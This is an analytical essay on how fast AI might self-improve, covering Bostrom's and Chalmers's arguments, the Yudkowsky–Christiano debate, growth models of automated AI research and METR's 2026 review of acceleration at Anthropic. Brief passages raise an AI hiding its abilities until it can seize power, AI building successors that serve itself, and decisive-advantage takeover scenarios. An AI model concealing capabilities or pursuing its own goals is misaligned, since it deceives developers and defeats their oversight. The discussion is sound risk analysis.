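Write I for intelligence, O for effort and R for difficulty, so that dI/dt = O ÷ R. While people do nearly all of the work, O may be roughly constant, and with constant difficulty the system improves by the same amount each year. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the system itself contributes most of the effort. If O then equals c × I:

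- with R constant, dI/dt = (c ÷ R) × I, and intelligence grows exponentially;
- with R rising in proportion to I, the two effects cancel, and intelligence goes back to growing by a fixed amount each year;
- with R falling as 1 ÷ I, dI/dt is proportional to I², and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time.

A hard takeoff is therefore plausible if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays low around the human level. Bostrom argued that it might, for example because the system could already have more hardware available than it can use well, or could suddenly become able to read everything people have written. But researchers can't measure recalcitrance separately from progress, so the equation mainly shows what someone who predicts a fast takeoff has to defend.

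The equation also helps to show why a small lead might become decisive. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom noted that in past technology races the second country usually followed within a few months to a few years. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If a takeoff takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up begins, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

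Being 64 times as capable at research doesn't automatically give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The leader must still turn that ability into weapons, money or control over other people's computers before its rivals react, and then choose to use the advantage. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years and did not destroy the Soviet Union. The essay adds that AI could make a monopoly easier to keep by greatly improving surveillance and control. It also argues that a single power could emerge in the long run even from a soft takeoff, since a ruler could reprogram its machine servants to stay obedient.

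### Chalmers and Thorstad

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to AI above the human level, and that this will soon lead to superintelligence. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, lack of motivation or other obstacle prevents it.

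The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed. This rules out a possibility Good left open, that each improvement might be smaller than the last. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities seems small on an absolute scale, yet of the two, only Turing could help invent the computer.

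By "soon" Chalmers meant within decades. His argument, if it works, establishes that superintelligence is likely without establishing a hard takeoff.

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) denies that Chalmers and Bostrom have supported even the growth their arguments need. Improvement would have to keep accelerating through many rounds to get from human level to something vastly beyond it, and Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence. Good ideas usually become harder to find. For example, keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling at its regular pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall on whichever part of the process is hardest to speed up, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance.

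Thorstad is right that one comparison between humans can't support the proportionality thesis over hundreds of rounds. But his evidence from chips doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI systems might supply far more than 18 times as much research labour. Researchers use formal growth models to study whether the labour would grow faster than the difficulty. A takeoff could also matter to sponsors well before it reached the levels Thorstad doubts, because a few rounds of rapid improvement might give one project a dangerous lead.

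### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

By 2018 Paul Christiano had become the main defender of gradual takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, he started from the premise that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention before the invention itself. The worse version is often still valuable, so developers build it and investors pay for improvements. Applied to AI research, this means that systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are great at it. By the time the strongest arrive, weaker ones will have sped up research and changed the economy. Christiano's argument did not rely on Hanson's expectation that the first human-level AIs would be software copies of human brains.

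This is "slow" only by Christiano's economic test, in which world output still doubles within four years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. It reports researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and will become significantly superhuman within another year. On that timeline, a government that took four years to pass a law would miss the whole transition. Christiano also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

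In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the matter in a chat room. Yudkowsky answered the point about mediocre systems by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next round. Raising k from 0.999 to 1.001 is a tiny change with a huge effect. At 0.999, a single neutron leads to a total of about 1,000 before the reaction dies. At 1.001, the reaction grows without limit, and after 10,000 rounds each starting neutron has about 22,000 descendants. Mediocre self-improvement might therefore come only a month before great self-improvement, or perhaps only an hour before.

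The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how long a round takes. If each round of AI improvement took a month, 10,000 rounds would take over 800 years. Just above the threshold, growth is slow unless the rounds are very short, and becomes explosive only if k keeps rising. Christiano's picture also has no single threshold of this kind, because AI and people do research together. A coding assistant that saves researchers an hour already helps improve AI, and the share of the work that needs people can shrink gradually.

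Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether human evolution is a good guide to AI progress. Yudkowsky expects AI to cross a threshold like the one that separates humans from chimpanzees, since human brains are not radically different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans built nuclear reactors. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could miss large, easy gains in those abilities. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would pick up such gains as they appeared. His reply weakens the comparison considerably, though companies can also overlook easy gains.

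Yudkowsky had two further reasons to doubt that the world would change first. Regulators might keep useful AI off the market, and a system that wanted to take power might hide its abilities until it could succeed. Economic statistics would then look ordinary until very late. Of the two, the possibility of deception matters more to sponsors, because a developer misled by the system could honestly but wrongly report steady progress to them.

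According to the summary of the debate, a slow takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but only a few very large actors have much control over the result. In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI controls the whole process, if a working theory of alignment exists beforehand.

### A funder questions the hypothesis

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. He put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who supported the institute, and they published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). In it, Tallinn put the chance of a hard takeoff this century in double digits. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined them on a phone call and doubted that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what actually happened.

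Karnofsky accepted that a superhuman AI might appear suddenly but questioned whether it would act on its own. He imagined a program like Google Maps. The user would enter a goal, and the program would predict the results of many possible actions and display the best plan without carrying it out, just as Google Maps shows a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought such a program could be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. Switching it on a day before anyone else might be a decisive advantage, and a greedy owner would ask for superweapons before asking for a better AI.

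In this kind of hard takeoff, the goals of whoever controls the system matter more than ever. The scenario drops the assumption that the system will have the wrong goals, and it doesn't require recursive self-improvement.

Tallinn answered that anyone could turn the adviser into an agent by adding a short program that repeatedly asked it for the best action and carried out the answer. Competing owners would have a strong reason to do this, since waiting for human instructions wastes time. Someone could also ask it how to improve its own code. Karnofsky thought a selfish owner who understood the danger would refuse to let the system change beyond recognition, and wouldn't trust research to keep it friendly.

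Tallinn then pointed out that three things had to be true together: the first AGI had to be an adviser, it had to have no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to make a more dangerous kind. He gave the combination less than a 10% chance. Even three independent conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold only about half the time. The same test applies to the argument about sponsors, which also needs three premises to be true at once.

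Karnofsky remained unconvinced that the institute's work would help. He thought that narrower AI tools would probably make its research obsolete before AGI arrived. The two had traced their disagreement to specific claims about how people would build and use AI, but had no evidence that could settle them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky later helped to found, published a proposal for Hanson to study the opposite case, in which no single actor dominates AI.

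### Which predictions have held up

Hanson seems to have been wrong to expect brain copies, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. He also argued that a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. But language models gained abilities in many fields from one general training method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky's seed AI, a program that rewrites its own code, has not produced the leading systems either. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* predicted in 2008 that a real AI's code would be fairly small and that its mind would consist mostly of learned numbers, which even the AI might struggle to redesign. This describes today's neural networks well. Training the strongest of them takes enormous computing power, so large companies with rich sponsors have run the leading projects. Several of these companies have stayed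 close to one another in capability.

Christiano's claim that weaker systems would help with AI research first has held up. Codex, which OpenAI released in 2021, helped programmers write code, and assistants have become more useful in the five years since, but no superintelligence has appeared. If Codex counts as mediocre self-improvement, Yudkowsky's gap of a month was far too short. He could reply that the month starts only when an AI can do original AI research by itself.

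Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on one of their few testable disagreements, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano had put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's judgement by a factor of about two, but it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics and is only indirect evidence about how a takeoff would unfold.

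Karnofsky expected developers to use powerful AI only as an adviser until they were very confident it was safe to let it act. Companies now sell agents that run code and use the internet with little supervision, much as Tallinn feared. Karnofsky also thought people would probably have to understand and formalise general intelligence before building it, but developers have made a lot of progress without doing so.

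World output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone one, so Christiano's economic forecast is untested. No project has yet had an AI that can carry on AI research without people. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to come at that point, and Bostrom expected a short lead to become decisive then. Both Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted fairly steady progress until then, so the steady progress of recent years is weak evidence for either.

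## Mathematical models of AI systems doing AI research

Bostrom's equation depends on how hard a system is to improve, which nobody can measure except by watching it improve. More recent models use a measure from the economics of innovation called the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times a technology doubles in quality when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. Modelers can estimate r from the work of human researchers and then ask what would happen if AI systems took over that work.

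Eth and Davidson (2025) built a simple model of this kind for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed that AI systems could do every task involved in improving AI software, including algorithms, training methods, data and the programs built around an AI model, and that the amount of computer hardware stopped growing. Hardware would probably keep growing in reality, but new chips take years to arrive, whereas an improved AI can return to research almost at once. If progress could keep accelerating even on fixed hardware, the time needed to build chip factories would not prevent a fast takeoff.

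### How the model works

Eth and Davidson explain the mechanism with an example in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one researcher. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months to produce it. If the one after that needs 18 papers, four researchers take four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

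If the second doubling needs only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the one before. An endless series of them would be over in 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

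The same reasoning works for any value of r:

1. Each doubling of cumulative research gives r doublings of software. One doubling of software therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, and must multiply it by 2^(1/r) again. It therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last doubling did.
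3. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, who do the research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, this factor is 1 and software grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In the examples with papers, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

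Suppose that the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly how fast Eth and Davidson thought AI software was improving when they wrote. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
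| 0.7 | 135% | 7 years | 27 years |

An r above 1 means progress accelerates, but it doesn't guarantee a hard takeoff. Even with r = 2, the whole rise takes more than a year and a half, although the last few doublings pass in weeks.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Eth and Davidson guess that it might fall to a month or two once AI takes over the research, because the workforce would suddenly be much larger. If it fell to one month, every time in the table would shrink to a sixth. Ten doublings would then take about three months if r = 2, six months if r = 1.2, ten months if r = 1 and four and a half years if r = 0.7. A takeoff could therefore start fast even if it later slowed down. With r = 0.7, the first five doublings would take only about 300 days and make the software 32 times as good. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly to a year of recent progress from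 software, hardware and spending combined, but it would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of an AI research workforce from the amount of text that AI systems can produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an error of about a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computation than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would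 then do only as much work as a few thousand people.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research effort grew. For example, Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which the median type of algorithm across all of computing became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, but the estimate is very crude because most programmers don't invent algorithms.

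Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, made more careful estimates for particular fields. Its central values of r were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic puzzle. The uncertainty is large even within one field. For computer vision, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was 0.8 to 2.4.

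Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They thought r might be up to twice as high after counting improvements to a model after its main training, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities as well as efficiency. Their best guess was then between 1 and 4. But the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. By the formula above, each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and 71% as long if r is 2.

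*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. Its central values for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third, which lies entirely above 1, excludes a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill think better experiments would help more than further analysis of the same weak data.

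Chan and colleagues used the central values to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. They write A for the quality of software and E for research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much adding researchers who work at the same time speeds up research. With full automation and fixed hardware, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as A grows if λ exceeds β, and r is λ ÷ β. The averages over the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.39) = 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

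The λ of 1.4 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2^1.4 = 2.6 times as fast. In growth models, doubling the number usually makes research at most twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Something else that grew alongside the number of researchers, such as computing power, may have contributed to the progress. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

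Chan and colleagues discuss this possible error and several others. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, give large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might run out of such inventions, and past data would then overstate r. Leaving out improvements made after the main training would understate r, as would treating a brilliant AI researcher as equivalent to several mediocre ones, if no number of mediocre ones could make the same discovery. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

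These estimates partly answer David Thorstad's objection that ideas become harder to find. Improving chips took more and more researchers, but chips improved so much that r for computing hardware was still far above 1. Eth and Davidson put it at about 7, though their figure is for research spending rather than labour and may be too high. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas become harder to find. Thorstad also doubts that rapid growth could last for many rounds, which is harder to answer. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to 0, because a fixed amount of hardware can only do so much. They think the limit is probably far above human ability, but nobody knows how soon r would drop below 1 on the way there.

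The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Davidson co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill worked on both the estimates of r and the main study of whether computing power would hold AI researchers back.

### The compute bottleneck

Researchers usually have to train AI models to find out whether their ideas work. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the amount of hardware stayed the same, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. This could leave most of them with little useful to do, a possibility known as the compute bottleneck.

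Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the problem with a production function, a formula that relates the output of some activity to its inputs. Let K be the computing power available for research and L the amount of research labour:

effective research = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of computing power. The number σ, called the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When σ is 1, the formula is undefined, and K^γ × L^(1 − γ) replaces it.

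An example makes the role of σ clearer. Start with one unit of each input and γ = ½, which gives one unit of effective research. Then multiply the labour by 1,000 without adding any computing power:

| σ | Effective research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 330 |

If σ is 0, the inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, so extra labour adds nothing. Adding labour can raise effective research without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

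If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1, as in Eth and Davidson's model. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 when the inputs are equally important. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

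They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the developers used much more of it per employee. A stronger response to the price change means that computing power and labour can replace each other more easily. The estimate was σ = 2.58, high enough for AI researchers to make up for much of the missing hardware.

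Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that researchers need a certain number of experiments at nearly the scale of the best current models, rather than a certain amount of computing power. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

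The two results conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what developers were buying as they shifted their spending from labour towards computing power. If they were buying computing power itself, they spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper relative to labour, which suggests that one input can replace the other. If they were buying large experiments, that share grew even though the experiments were becoming relatively more expensive, presumably because researchers couldn't do without them.

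More efficient software would allow more experiments on the same hardware if the scale researchers need stays fixed, but not if it grows with the best models. Eth and Davidson point out that if people could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that researchers need to experiment at the scale of the best current model. More efficient software makes that model more powerful too, so the same hardware still allows the same number of experiments at its scale.

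Much therefore depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate does not affect whether an explosion happens, but if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, they might escape the bottleneck. They could also waste fewer experiments by finding bugs beforehand and stopping a run as soon as its result was clear.

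The data do not show which of the two versions is correct. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went to training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments that a developer could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also depends heavily on how they calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

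### Research that has to happen in sequence

Another objection is that adding researchers can't speed up some research, because each step depends on the result of the last. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) compares this to Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a computer gets with more processors. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, N processors finish it 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N) times as fast as one. If a tenth of a research project must happen in sequence, 1,000 workers finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million still finish it less than ten times as fast.

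In Liang's model, the sequential part of a project consists of novel decisions, which an AI cannot work out from what it already knows and must leave to a person. Better AI reduces the human work in a project, but doubling the project's size still doubles that work. Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from assuming that a constant share of decisions is novel. The result would not hold if AI systems learned enough during a project to make more of the decisions themselves. Liang also leaves out AI systems that pursue their own goals, since they would not need people to tell them what to do.

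Eth and Davidson assume that AI can do all of the research, including the novel parts. Liang's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will reach that point soon, but it doesn't show what would happen afterwards. Even then, AI would have to solve some problems before others, and hardware would limit how quickly it could work through them. It might still do so much faster than people do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent model in which partial automation has a similar limit. Better software lets the same hardware do more research and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the slower of these two processes determines how quickly research capacity grows. An explosion requires the returns from the slower one to exceed 1. A high r calculated from efficiency alone would not be enough if the share of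 tasks that only people can do shrank slowly.

### Generation time

In the worked example with r = 2, the tenth doubling ends after about 20 months. Under the formula, infinitely many further doublings follow within the next three weeks. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. In his paper, published in August 2026, he asks what it would take for growth to head towards infinity at a definite date, which he calls singular growth.

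Most models of AI research use an equation of the form dA/dt = k × A^p. If p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. (Ord calls this exponent r, but it is not the same as Eth and Davidson's r. In their model p = 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.) The equation treats improvement as continuous, with every gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, somebody must design, train and test a new system before it can contribute, and the time this takes is called the generation time.

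When AI improves in separate generations, singular growth requires that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and that their gains add up to an unlimited total. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation met both conditions, because each generation took half as long as the last. Ord finds the same model in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If generations instead last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they shrink too slowly for their total length to be finite, so ability never reaches infinity at a definite date, however large the gains from each generation are.

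Growth can still be extremely fast without being singular. Suppose that each generation takes three months and squares the system's ability. Starting from 2, ability rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. Continuous models produce such growth only with unusual equations. When Ord includes the time each generation takes, it is the normal result if AI improves itself at an increasing rate.

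In the earlier example, where r = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the tenth doubling lasts eight days. But Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Suppose that a run ends every three months, that developers can use new research only then, and that each run can absorb everything discovered since the last. The software is then 71 times as good as at the start after 18 months, 536 times after 21 months and about 18,000 times after 24. It becomes a thousand times as good only about four months later than it would without the wait for training runs, but it improves in much larger jumps. The version at 24 months is more than 30 times as good as the one it replaces, so developers would have no chance to test systems of intermediate ability.

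The delay is longer if each generation can be at most twice as good as its predecessor. The first three doublings then take 6, 4.2 and 3 months as before, and each of the other seven takes three months. The thousandfold improvement takes 34 months instead of 20, and growth settles into a doubling every three months. Generation time therefore has the greatest effect when improvement per generation is also limited.

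Developers would probably try to shorten training. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to finish three times as fast and the rest to train a system that was effectively ten times as large. Developers could also make improvements to a model after its main training, and these take much less time than the training itself. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

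Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the program around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced people, then level off at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally slow as it approached some limit. He stresses that this could still be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

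### What the models imply about speed and goals

The speed premise requires the rise from AGI to superintelligence to be too quick for people to respond. But in the models, software that is a thousand times as good usually means that the same computers can run a thousand times as many researchers, rather than more intelligent ones. Ord calls this a labour explosion. It would probably also produce more intelligent systems, because the researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency. But nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, so r alone doesn't give the length of a takeoff.

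Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These are judgements based on uncertain inputs, so they support treating a hard takeoff as a serious possibility, but not assuming that it will happen. Chan and colleagues thought in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they expected newer systems to be close.

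People might not recognise an explosion early enough to respond. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, this would show that progress was accelerating, but not how far it would go. According to Ord, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out singular growth, because such growth depends on what happens at levels of ability that no system has reached yet. The choice of measure can also change the apparent trend. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a given player have grown exponentially.

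These equations relate software quality to labour, computing power and time, and have no variable for the system's goals. If two groups of AI systems do the same research equally fast, they produce the same growth curve, even if one is building successors that serve its sponsor and the other is building successors that serve itself. A sponsor who wants new medicines and one who wants to dominate its rivals would also get the same curve from the same r and hardware. The results are the same for any value of q, the probability that the system ends up with its sponsor's goals.

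In the models, sponsors matter only because they pay for the hardware and can influence how much of it the developer devotes to AI research. The worked example assumes that at every doubling the AI researchers keep this hardware and nobody tells them to stop. Eth and Davidson say they are describing what would happen if companies pursued their own short-term interests and nobody coordinated to slow things down. They also consider whether people might add restrictions whenever progress seemed too fast and relax them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic. The models don't cover whether a sponsor would keep control of the machines, which determines whether it could still switch them off after the fifth or the tenth doubling.

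## METR's 2026 assessment of AI-driven progress at Anthropic

Models of AI improving AI need figures that usually only AI companies have, such as how fast their unreleased systems are improving and how much of the research AI does. In 2026 Anthropic shared many of its own figures with Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems. METR staff studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI.

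### What METR examined

METR wanted to know whether progress inside Anthropic had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether some bottleneck would soon slow it again. According to METR's summary, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied test scores for internal models and data on computing power, staff numbers, the amount of code its employees produced, spending on AI agents, and gains in training efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not about the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

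The unreleased models matter because a company can use its newest AI for research before selling it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Testing only the products on sale would have missed all three.

METR's main measure was the AECI, an index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. It is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. If models used to gain ten points a year and now gain twenty, the pace has doubled. The index has no natural zero and a point has no fixed practical value, so a doubled pace doesn't mean that the newest model is twice as capable as the last one.

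### A doubled pace

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the interviews and non-public data, METR judges overall that the company improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project came to accept the estimate, but they still disagreed among themselves.

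The result depends partly on the unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer systems. Mowshowitz adds that with the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

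A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration can look alike for a year. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and one model adds an extra ten points at once. The index then rises by 22 points that year instead of 12, or 1.8 times the usual rate, but it rises by only 12 the year after. Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, has tested whether AI capabilities have accelerated by comparing several kinds of trend, including a straight line, a line that bends once, and curves that keep getting steeper. METR got its 1.9 by comparing the periods before and after one date, so that figure alone can't show that the curve is still getting steeper.

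METR gives two reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at work that is hard to grade. Progress may also have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast. But the acceleration might also be larger than METR's estimate, because some growth rates rose further near the end of the period and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

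The result surprised even METR. It had expected ideas to get harder to find, and progress to depend so heavily on computing power that any large acceleration would require a remarkable increase in something else. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The surprise makes the finding somewhat more credible, since METR was not looking to confirm something it already believed. METR also doesn't accept payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

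### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but says this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably contributed heavily in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and AI's share then grew.

Suppose the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would now be 1.2, so AI multiplies progress by 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7. With the same 80% share, AI multiplies progress by about 1.2 if the new pace is 1.3, and by about 2.1 if it is 3. METR's uncertainty therefore includes both a modest and a very large effect of AI on research.

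People still run Anthropic's research, and employees told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. METR saw signs, however, that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR judged AI not yet able to make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Ord would already call this recursive self-improvement, because AI is helping to improve AI. Many commentators on METR's report reserve the term for AI that designs its successor without people, and by that definition recursive self-improvement has not begun at Anthropic.

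The difference matters for the argument about sponsors. As long as employees choose the research goals and decide which results to act on, Anthropic can still slow or redirect the work, and its funders can press it to do so. A doubled pace gives them less time to decide between model generations but leaves the decision with them.

### The 12-fold estimates and other evidence from staff

The most dramatic numbers came from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not translate directly into a gain for the whole company.

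METR had raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little information about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the questions were crude and their framing may have affected the answers. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

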